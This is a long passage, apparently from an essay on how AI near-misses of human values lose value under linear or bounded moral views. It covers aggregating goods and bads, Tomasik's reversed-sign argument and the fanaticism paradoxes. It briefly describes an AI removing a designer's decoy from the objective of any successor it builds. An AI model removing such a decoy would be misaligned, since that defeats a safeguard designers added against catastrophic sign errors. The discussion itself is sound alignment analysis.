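At one part in a million, the misery fills one system. Separate aggregation subtracts f(1), or one half, from a total for goods of almost 1, leaving about half. At one part in 100,000, the misery fills ten systems, and subtracting f(10), or 0.91, leaves about 9%. If bads have no limit, so that each system of misery subtracts a full unit, the total is about −9, which is nine times as far below extinction as the best future is above it. Under a linear value function, the loss is only two parts in 100,000.

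When goods are close to their ceiling and bads have the same limit, the fraction of value retained under separate aggregation is about K/(b + K), where b is the amount of bad. This fraction depends on the absolute amount of bad rather than its share of the whole, and more good can't compensate because it would add almost no value. If an AI uses 1,000 of its million systems well and wastes the rest harmlessly, it retains 99.9% of the value on all of these bounded views. If it instead uses all but ten well and fills those ten with misery, it retains 9% or less under separate aggregation.

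### How little bad is too much

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this reasoning to all 10²² stars within reach. If common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling and the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, then one part in 10²² of bads is enough to lose half of the achievable value. They conclude that separately aggregating views require a future with essentially no bads at all. MacAskill's *Better Futures* compares this to the $400 trillion of wealth in the world today, of which one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. (The collection gives an even smaller figure, which seems to be a slip.)

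The requirement is less strict in absolute terms. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people at any time, so it would take a hundred billion miserable people, more than ten times the Earth's present population, to lose half of the value. A million miserable people would reduce the value by about 0.001%. But a hundred billion people spread over 10²² stars is one for every hundred billion stars, and it is hard to see how any civilization could guarantee a rate that low.

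Raising the ceiling doesn't solve the problem. On a symmetric view, one system of misery subtracts exactly as much value as one system of flourishing would achieve on its own. If the ceiling K is a thousand systems, a system of misery subtracts only 0.1% of the maximum value, but common-sense utopia also achieves only 0.1%. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a view no longer matches the intuition that made a low ceiling attractive.

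An overwhelmingly happy future can contain far more suffering than these limits allow. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings. It classifies the event as an s-risk, a risk of astronomical suffering, but not as an existential risk. On a linear view that weights happy and unhappy lives equally, the event removes one ten-billionth of the future's value. For the symmetric separate view, suppose K is 10¹⁸ lives, the total for a common-sense utopia that lasts a billion years and whose people each live for a century. The event then leaves only about one ten-millionth of the value.

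Under separate aggregation, a civilization can also become worse by growing, even if its quality of life stays the same. If one part in a million is bad and K is one system, value peaks at about 1,000 systems, at 99.8% of the ceiling, then falls to 50% at a million systems and 0.1% at a billion. If bads have no limit, the total at a billion systems is about −999.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit objected to a similar result, which he named the Absurd Conclusion. In his example, one person in ten billion has a life not worth living, and everyone else has an excellent one. Suppose each additional good life within a period adds less value than the last, while every bad life counts in full. This population is then very bad if everyone lives in the same century, but very good if the same people are spread over ten billion centuries. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*,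 argue that treating space and time alike wouldn't remove the absurdity. Life on Earth might then be good overall, while life on Earth and many other planets together would be bad, even if no planet was worse than Earth.

### The tipping problem

Joint aggregation avoids these results because additional good always offsets additional bad, but it is extremely sensitive to small changes when the two are nearly equal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future with a million galaxies of bads and exactly enough galaxies of goods to offset them, which is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes that future mostly great. In the example with a million systems, an even split between flourishing and misery has zero value. If five systems change from misery to flourishing, the net balance is ten flourishing systems and the future achieves 91% of the possible value.

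On a linear view, goods and bads cancel in the same way, so a future with half a million flourishing systems and half a million miserable ones has the same value as extinction. But a net gain of ten systems is worth only one part in 100,000 of the best future. The tipping problem comes from combining full cancellation with a low ceiling on value, so anyone who accepts both has to accept the jump.

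A joint view also allows a great deal of misery once the future is past the tipping point, and this consequence matters more for AI. A future with 510,000 systems of flourishing and 490,000 of misery still achieves 99.995% of the possible value. Few people drawn to a bounded view because common-sense utopia appeals to them would call that future nearly perfect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that joint views may favour extinction if badness has no limit or a very distant one. In one illustration, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. Extinction is then better than a gamble between the two whenever the chance of the worst is above one in 10,001. On a linear view that places the worst future at −1, the chance would have to be above one half. An exception is when aliens would settle our part of the universe after our extinction and would be even more likely to make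 it terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that the most plausible of the tolerant bounded views would have this implication. The same calculation applies to separate views with no limit on bads, which also count the smaller bads in otherwise successful futures.

### Whether badness can have a limit

A limit on badness would block the argument for extinction, but it also has strange implications. Suppose a world contains a thousand systems of misery and nothing good. On the symmetric separate view, its value is −0.999, so further misery can lower the value by at most 0.001. Adding a hundredth of a system of flourishing would raise the value by 0.0099. On this view, it would therefore be worth adding a million more systems of misery to get that small amount of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this result totally wrong.

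Joint views with a lower limit have a similar problem with gambles. In the same world, a coin toss might either add a billion systems of misery or add just enough good to cancel the existing misery. The gamble's expected value is about −0.5, compared with −0.999 for leaving things alone, so these views favour the gamble.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argued that additional suffering never becomes less bad, so its total badness can't have a ceiling. He also thought it implausible to put a ceiling on only the value of good lives, and concluded that neither should have one. Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, held that Parfit's argument against one view that limits value fails, but offered a more general objection of his own.

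Moorhouse and MacAskill judge that the least implausible kind of bounded view is perhaps one that aggregates goods and bads separately and sets no meaningful limit on badness. This is also the strictest view in the table. If they are right, people who adopt a bounded view because they want a wide range of futures to count as excellent will find that only futures almost free of suffering do.

### When the AI combines goods and bads differently

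An AI's objective may combine goods and bads differently from true value. Suppose the objective is joint and 300,000 of the million systems contain misery. The AI already scores over 99.999% of its maximum, so it has almost no reason to fix them. That future has 40% of the achievable value if true value is linear and almost none if it is separate.

In the reverse case, the AI aggregates goods and bads separately and can't reduce the share of bads below one in a million. Its score peaks at about 1,000 systems, so it leaves the other 999,000 empty to avoid the small amount of suffering they would contain. If true value is linear, this loses 99.9% of the achievable value.

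### When a near-miss is worse than a complete miss

In all of these examples, the share of bads was assumed. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to prevent suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that trying to give an AI human values may itself produce more bads. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips has no goal of creating minds, but one with a slightly distorted version of human values may create enormous numbers of creatures similar to the ones people sympathize with, and some of the distortions would make these creatures suffer.

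Tomasik's simplest example is the misplaced minus sign from the opening section, which makes the outcome worse when human values are described more precisely. He compares this to an email that an IT worker, Charles Delavan, wrote during the 2016 US presidential election. By his own account, Delavan meant to call a fraudulent message to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Attackers got into the chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

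The other example is somewhat more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates have severe depression, anxiety or other illnesses. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind than in the reversed case, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

No single set of values is safest in both cases. An objective that counted only happiness would limit the harm from a reversed sign, since the AI would prevent happiness instead of creating agony. But it would still lead the AI to create the distorted minds. An objective that counted only suffering would give the AI no reason to create them, but it would be disastrous if its sign were reversed.

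### What the argument assumes about the error

Most of the errors in earlier sections don't have this effect. The mind without boredom in Yudkowsky's example repeats one pleasant experience forever, which may be worthless but isn't agony. Wasted resources and slightly wrong weights also leave value at or above zero as long as they produce nothing bad. Tomasik's argument depends on an error that leaves the AI interested in creating minds, or in the things that make lives terrible, but gets the condition of those minds wrong. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, wellbeing would be an omitted component whose minimum is far below zero.

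An AI could also cause such harm without misunderstanding what people want. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI aligned with today's values could preserve, amplify, and even lock in their moral blind spots. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent astronomical suffering. An objective can thus match what people now want and still be a near-miss of what is truly good.

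The shape of value also affects the comparison. Suppose that a near-miss AI fills its million systems with a mixture of flourishing and misery, while an alien AI creates nothing that matters morally and so scores zero. The near-miss is worse only if the share of misery is above these levels:

| How value counts bads | Share of misery |
|---|---|
| Linear, same weight as goods | 50% |
| Linear, ten times the weight | 9% |
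| Joint, bounded | 50% |
| Separate, same limit as goods | 50% |
| Separate, counting twice as much, with a limit | 1 in a million |
| Separate, no limit on bads | 1 in a million |

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of goods. On a linear view with those weights, a near-miss would have to turn between an eleventh and a fifth of its resources into misery to be worse than a complete miss. On separate views, about one system of misery is enough to make it worse, unless goods and bads have equal limits and equal weights. If all the minds suffer, as in Tomasik's example of distorted happiness, the near-miss is worse on every view in the table.

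However, the alien AI might also cause harm. Tomasik notes that a paperclip maximizer would simulate people in unbearable pain if this helped with some useful computation, whereas an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. Many distorted objectives might also lead an AI to create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would. For these reasons, he doesn't claim that near-misses are worse on the whole. He suspects that errors similar to a reversed sign could be devastating enough to make them worse, even if such errors are unlikely, but he says he has no firm opinion.

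### How likely such errors are

Tomasik gives a rough calculation for someone who wants only to minimize suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Perfect success would remove that millionth, while reversing the goal's sign would produce the maximum. Describing this goal to an AI then does more harm than good if the chance of reversal is above about one in a million. The result depends on ignoring happiness. Someone who counts the best and worst futures as equally far from zero would accept almost a 50% chance of reversal if the alternative was an empty universe.

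Tomasik also suggests that the risk from near-misses rises and then falls as alignment research improves. With no research, an AI's values would be far from human values, and with perfect research they would match, so the risk is close to zero in both cases. Nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on. He thinks that people worried about near-misses would do better to study how to avoid them than to push for more or less alignment research in general.

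One reply is that people's values are near-misses of each other, yet these small differences seldom lead anyone to want the worst possible world. Tomasik grants that similar brains and instincts make the most extreme changes in human values unlikely, but an AI might lack those safeguards. He also notes that many Christians and Muslims have regarded the eternal torture of most people as just, so human values offer only limited reassurance.

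Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, shares the worry about reversed signs. He thinks, or at least hopes, that few objectives lead to outcomes worse than death, because most simple ones would merely kill everyone. For that reason, he wants AI designs to stay well away from those few. It should be possible to choose designs that no single error could turn into one of them, whereas any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably one error away from destroying it.

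Designers could try to guard against a reversed sign by adding a decoy to the objective, so that the AI treats some harmless event, such as a meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper, as the worst thing possible. If the objective's sign were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of suffering. Yudkowsky objects that the AI would realize the event is likely only because its own objective mentions it, and would remove the decoy from any successor it built. Designers could instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, but they would have to give it little enough weight that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent it.

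Yudkowsky prefers that early AIs carry out limited tasks without a full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. If the people who label training examples give death and everything worse the same label, reversing the objective doesn't direct the AI to the worst outcomes. He warns that an AI might still work out the difference in other ways. The method also has a drawback for anyone who considers a universe of misery worse than extinction, because the objective gives the AI no reason to prefer extinction.

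## Whether value is linear or bounded

Harmless waste removes far more of the achievable value if value is linear than if it levels off early. No experiment can show which shape is right. The evidence consists of moral arguments and judgments about cases, and both shapes have consequences that most people find hard to accept.

### The case for linear value

If the good that a flourishing star system adds never depends on what exists elsewhere, the tenth such system adds as much as the first, and a million are a million times as good as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views with this property separable and hold that only linear views are separable at large scales.

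Without separability, faraway events can matter in odd ways. Let value be r/(r + 10), where r is the number of flourishing systems in the universe, and suppose people must choose between adding 4 such systems for certain and taking an even chance of adding 10 or none:

| Flourishing systems elsewhere | Value of 4 for certain | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.9123 | 0.9129 |

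On a bounded view, the certain option is better if the rest of the universe is empty, but the gamble is better if a distant galaxy holds 100 flourishing systems, even though that galaxy and ours can never affect each other. On a linear view, the gamble is better in both cases because it adds 5 systems on average.

Another argument appeals to equality. If the billionth happy life adds less value than the first, although the person living it is just as happy, some people seem to count for less than others. A defender of a bound can answer that nobody's life is worth less to the person living it, and that the bound only limits how much adding people improves a world. This answer is more convincing for creating people than for helping people who already exist, because relieving the last of a billion people in pain matters as much as relieving the first.

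Bounded views can also neglect beings whose moral status is in doubt. Suppose value is capped at 1, and helping a thousand beings who matter morally is worth 0.5. Helping a thousand humans then has an expected value of 0.5, while helping a billion digital minds that have a 10% chance of mattering morally has an expected value of only about 0.1. On a linear view, helping the digital minds does 100,000 times as much expected good as helping the humans.

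Some views that look bounded turn out to be linear in resources. Under average utilitarianism, a larger population is not better in itself. But if a being's wellbeing could rise in proportion to the resources it receives, a civilization could give everything to one such being, and average wellbeing would rise in proportion to the civilization's resources. Value could still be bounded if a second copy of the same life adds little, because it would level off once a civilization had produced every kind of life worth living. But the number of different good lives is probably enormous, so this bound would be very high.

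### The case for a bound

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Common-sense utopia needs only one of the 10²² stars within reach, so on a linear view the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good as the guarantee. Most people would call anyone who wanted that gamble a fanatic, and philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to stake everything on tiny chances.

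The problem also arises with larger probabilities. MacAskill gives the example of choosing between a common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. On a linear view the gamble is twice as good, but MacAskill finds choosing it problematic. He considers such gambles the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism, though he also finds views with diminishing value very problematic and has no positive view he is excited about.

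A bound on value makes the guarantee better than this gamble only if the bound is low. If value is r/(r + K), where r is the number of common-sense utopias, then K is the number at which value reaches half its maximum. The 10% chance of 20 utopias is worth 0.1 × 20/(20 + K) and the guaranteed one is worth 1/(1 + K), so the gamble is better whenever K is above 18. Anyone who rejects the gamble because value levels off must therefore think that 18 such utopias would get at least halfway to the most that any future could be worth.

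People may reject the gamble for other reasons. It would probably kill everyone now alive, while common-sense utopia would let them and their families live on. A cleaner test would compare two futures that begin long after everyone alive today has died. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone can also think the gamble is better but wrong to take, because a theory of what is good is compatible with a ban on taking huge risks on other people's behalf. Someone with a linear view therefore need not make reckless choices. But someone who thinks the gamble is a worse prospect, and not just forbidden, still has to reject linear value.

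A cautious person can also reject MacAskill's gamble even if value is linear. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, such a person gives a chance p of a prize less weight than p. If the weight is p², a 10% chance counts as 1%, and the utopia 20 times the size contributes only 0.2, compared with 1 for the guarantee. But the gamble would be better again if the utopia were more than 100 times the size, so this approach only increases how large the utopia must be to make the gamble attractive. The theory also violates the axioms that define the fraction retained.

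### The trilemma about tiny probabilities

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has troubling consequences. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by about 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

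A theory can respond to this chain of offers in three ways:

- A reckless theory implies that the last ticket is better than the first. For any guaranteed good and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize makes the gamble better.
- A timid theory implies that some swap along the way is not an improvement. At that point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
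- A non-transitive theory implies that every swap is an improvement but that the last ticket is still no better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the third response aside. It also conflicts with the axioms behind the fraction retained.

Whether someone who maximizes expected value is reckless or timid depends on whether value has a ceiling. If it has none, then for any guaranteed good worth v and any nonzero probability p, there is a prize worth more than v/p, and a p chance of winning it has a higher expected value than the guaranteed good. If value has a ceiling, a guaranteed good worth 99.95% of that ceiling is better than a 99.9% chance of any prize.

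### The price of timidity

Beckstead and Thomas's first objection starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. If a winning ticket instead saved 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%, the raffle would seem clearly better. The same goes for each further change that multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller number by one. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, in which case at least one of the changes wasn't an improvement.

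The second objection is that the choice between options can depend on distant places, and it affects even bounded functions that avoid the simple version above. With 1 − e^(−r/K), the known contents of other galaxies make no difference to which option is better, but uncertain contents can. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy holds 40 × K flourishing lives. Plan C would add a trillion times that many lives in our galaxy, but only if the distant lives exist. Plan B would add 40 × K lives, but only in a case where the distant lives don't exist, which has a probability of one in ten trillion. Plan C would add a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, yet plan B scores more than 200,000 times higher because the distant lives have already brought value so close to the ceiling in the case where plan C works.

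Timid theories can also be extremely risk-averse when the good outcomes are very good. Suppose the outcomes of two options depend on a coin toss. On heads, the first option gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first brings an hour of misery and the second brings an hour and one second. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the first option is better under a timid theory, because the extra second of misery outweighs the benefit of a happy life 10⁷⁰ times as long.

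Bounded views can still favor acting on very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations lived terrible lives and hid the evidence. If history was good, the world's value is already close to the upper bound, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It might therefore be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone only if it is false.

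One could keep value linear and ignore extreme outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that this gives absurd results near the threshold. Creating one life with a probability just above the threshold would be better than creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternative because rejecting it has consequences like the following. People who reject fanaticism must decline attractive trades. They must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine their rankings. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that nobody can change, including events in ancient Egypt. And they must often reject a ranking of two gambles that they know they would accept if they learned more.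 Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reject this defence, so philosophers have not settled whether rejecting fanaticism is as implausible as Wilkinson argues.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, recommends a middle position to people who find fanaticism counterintuitive. They may have incomplete preferences, which neither favour the long shot over the sure thing nor rule it out. For a near-miss, this could mean that the fraction of value it retains has no exact figure. If someone would clearly take a 60% chance of the best future over common-sense utopia and clearly refuse a 10% chance, they may have no settled ranking in between. In that case, they can say only that common-sense utopia is worth between 10% and 60% as much as the best future.

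### The price of recklessness

The best-known problem for unbounded value is the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a one-half chance of 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than every outcome it can produce, and whatever someone won, they would want to swap it for another gamble of the same kind.

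Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar gamble exists for every reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected value. A reckless theory therefore violates at least one of two very plausible principles. The first is that a prospect is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could have. The second is that a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome would be at least as good whatever happened.

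Reckless theories also lead to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of some huge finite good is better than any guarantee, then the same tiny chance of an infinite good is also better. The best use of every reachable galaxy would matter less than the slightest increase in the chance of creating infinite value.

These objections might be weaker if people's intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, as some psychological research suggests. People who hear about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast reward in real life also suspect a trick, and that suspicion may affect how they judge imaginary cases with no possible trick.

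Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism to include the claim that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Avoiding that conclusion requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be, which Beckstead and Thomas find harder to defend than a limit on how good they can be. Someone who limits only how good outcomes can be would therefore still accept any bad outcome to avoid some tiny chance of an extreme disaster.

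### How high the ceiling has to be

The paradoxes and MacAskill's gamble support very different ceilings on value. The St Petersburg paradox requires prizes of unlimited value, so any ceiling prevents it, even one so high that value is almost linear across the whole affectable universe. MacAskill's gamble supports a ceiling so low that a few utopias would get most of the way to it. Waste loses little value only if the ceiling is about that low.

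Someone could accept every paradox as proof that value is bounded and still treat near-misses as a linear view would, if they thought the bound was high. The case for a low bound rests almost entirely on intuitions about gambles between wonderful futures and extinction. Those intuitions are strong, but they are also the ones that could most easily come from concern for people alive today.

### Bounding only what humanity adds

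Difference-making views apply the ceiling only to what humanity adds, so common-sense utopia can be close to the best possible whatever exists elsewhere.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that these views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option can't be worse than another if, for every level of total value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. Suppose a region of space is equally likely to be empty or to contain another civilization's 10 flourishing systems. Plan A adds 5 systems either way. Plan B adds 15 if the region is empty and none if it is occupied.

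| | Total if empty | Total if occupied | Expected score for the difference made, x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Plan B | 15 | 10 | 0.47 |

Plan A gives an even chance of 15 or 5 flourishing systems in total, while plan B gives an even chance of 15 or 10. Plan B is at least as likely to reach every total and more likely to reach 10, but the difference-making view ranks plan A higher because plan A is sure to add some systems. If the difference counted linearly, plan B would score higher, since it adds 7.5 systems on average and plan A adds 5. The violation therefore comes from combining the ceiling with a focus on differences.

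This is a serious objection to difference-making views as accounts of how good the universe is, since nothing about the universe makes plan A better. It is a weaker objection to them as accounts of what a person or a civilization cares about, because someone may want humanity's future to go well, and no rule about the total value of the universe shows that this wish is a mistake.

### What is best and what people want

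The correct morality and a person's considered values may correspond to value functions with different shapes. Most people want a home, health, friends, interesting work and a long life, none of which requires many star systems. Suppose an AI leaves humanity a galaxy with 500 billion stars and uses the other 20 billion galaxies for nothing of value. If a single star system is enough to satisfy half of everyone's personal wants, this outcome retains all but two parts in a trillion of what people want for themselves. On a linear impartial standard, it retains at most one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

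Many people care about both satiable personal wants and a linear impartial good. If someone weights the two equally, with each scaled to a maximum of 1, the outcome retains half of the achievable value, because satisfying the personal wants secures only their share of the total.

A standard based on wants could rate a mediocre future as nearly perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people in the future could engineer their preferences, and their children's, to be content with mediocre lives. They also suggest that common-sense utopia looks close to ideal for the same reason that the next pay rise seems likely to bring lasting happiness. Once people had it, they would see how much better things could be. But this explains the intuition away only if the later judgment is more accurate, and people who live in comfort may have stopped noticing how good their lives are.

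Evidence about what people value fits a curve that flattens early, but is hard to interpret. Research on charitable giving has found that the amount people are willing to pay often hardly depends on how many people they would help. Imagine a donor who would pay £20 to help a thousand people and £22 to help a hundred thousand. If those answers reflected the donor's value function, 1% of the resources would achieve 91% of the value. But donors have limited budgets, may be paying for the satisfaction of having helped, and might agree on reflection that every person counts equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such answers may just be irrational, in which case they would not show how people should respond to scale.

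The same question applies to how long a future lasts. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a classic statement of the view that extra years of happy life have limited value for the person living them. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, and find similar limits less plausible for other goods. Discounting future years also bounds their total value. If each year counts 2% less than the one before, the first 150 years contain 95% of the value of an equally good future that lasts forever. But Moorhouse and MacAskill list the wrong discount rate among the errors that could make a civilization lose most of its potential.

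### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how many futures come close to the best. They imagine the range of futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes for their own sake. A view is fussy if very few of those futures, say fewer than 1%, achieve at least half of the best feasible value. It is easygoing if many do. Their verdicts are:

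| View | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, unbounded | Fussy | Nearly all resources must go to very specific uses |
| Ceiling on the universe's value | Fussy | Almost linear for what humanity can add |
| High ceiling on the difference humanity makes | Fussy | Almost linear for the same reason |
| Low ceiling on the difference, goods and bads separate | Fussy | A tiny amount of bad loses half of the value |
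| Low ceiling on the difference, goods and bads together | Easygoing | Extra good offsets the bad, and a little net good is enough |

Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention views on which value grows faster than resources, for instance because a well-arranged whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. They find these views, which are fussier still, very implausible because such views would justify a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

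Only the last row is easygoing, and such views also have the tipping problem and violate stochastic dominance. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. The number of rows alone is weak evidence for this, since someone might find the last row more plausible than the other four together. Their conclusion depends on the objections to that row, but every other row faces serious objections too. The first leads to fanaticism, and the fourth implies that a civilization can become worse just by growing. Some of the verdicts also rely on assumptions that not every version of these views shares, such as a fat-tailed distribution of value across uses or a ceiling that value approaches slowly.

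Under a fussy view, some near-misses can lose little value, because fussiness is defined by futures that nobody steers toward the best outcome. Linear value is fussy by this definition, for example, but small proportional errors in the weights of a linear objective reduce value only slightly.

One reader accepted the essay's claim that most views are fussy, but replied that if society will probably miss the best futures anyway, it might do better to keep improving on its present course than to aim for them. Moorhouse answered that making great futures more likely is a useful rule of thumb that doesn't require staking everything on them, and that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hoped that the two aims mostly lead to the same actions, such as avoiding extreme concentrations of power. He also agreed that a society's value might depend on how it came about.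 If it does, separate periods don't contribute value independently, which weakens one of the assumptions behind linear value.

### Weighing the shapes under uncertainty

Since nobody knows which shape is right, one might average over the possibilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal credence to three views:

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
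| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. (The paper gives 54%, apparently a rounding error.) On this calculation, a near-miss that leads to common-sense utopia retains just over half of the achievable value.

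That figure depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying every number in a column by ten doesn't change the view the column represents, but it gives that view ten times as much influence on the average. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best future in every column, which assumes that the three views agree about how much better the best future is than extinction. One could assume instead that they agree about how much better extinction is than the worst future, or how much better the best future is than the worst.

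A further method compares the views in pairs. It is natural to assume that the unbounded view and the view bounded only above agree about how bad the worst future is, since both count bads without limit, and that the two bounded views agree about how good the best future is, since both place the same ceiling on goods. These assumptions require multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000.

To show what difference this makes, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. With extinction at 0 and the average for the best future rescaled to 1, the results are:

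| What the views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the same credences in the same three views, common-sense utopia is worth more than half as much as the best future in the first row, but less than a thousandth as much in the last. The upside-focused option is far worse than extinction in the first row, but ten times as good as the safety-focused option in the last.

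Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because those methods depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these methods, someone who learned this would have to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices between options of a known size. It seems absurd for a view on which scale matters to lose influence because the universe turned out to be large.

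They find it more plausible to give each view the same spread, measured by the standard deviation of its values across a fixed range of outcomes. Under their assumptions, the safety-focused option then comes out only slightly ahead of the upside-focused one, but the result depends on the range chosen. If the best and worst futures each have a 10% probability, and common-sense utopia and extinction each have 40%, the upside-focused option leads by 0.51 to 0.36, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.34 of the best future.

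Under both this method and the pairwise comparison, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that the fairest ways of handling the uncertainty are fussy. However, a near-miss that leads to common-sense utopia retains about a third of the value under one method and almost nothing under the other.

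Under the pairwise comparison, even slight credence in linear value dominates the average. With 1% credence in the unbounded view and the rest divided between the bounded ones, common-sense utopia is still worth less than 1% of the best future. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a blog post from December 2025, defends this kind of result, arguing that if something might be infinitely important, the possibility that it is less important is no objection. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that anyone who maximizes expected utility under moral uncertainty and has any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless too.

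They present this as a puzzle for people who favour that approach, and they mention others that avoid it. The result also concerns prizes of unlimited size. For the futures an AI could bring about, the influence of a small credence in linear value depends on the common scale, and nobody has found a way of choosing that scale that most philosophers accept.
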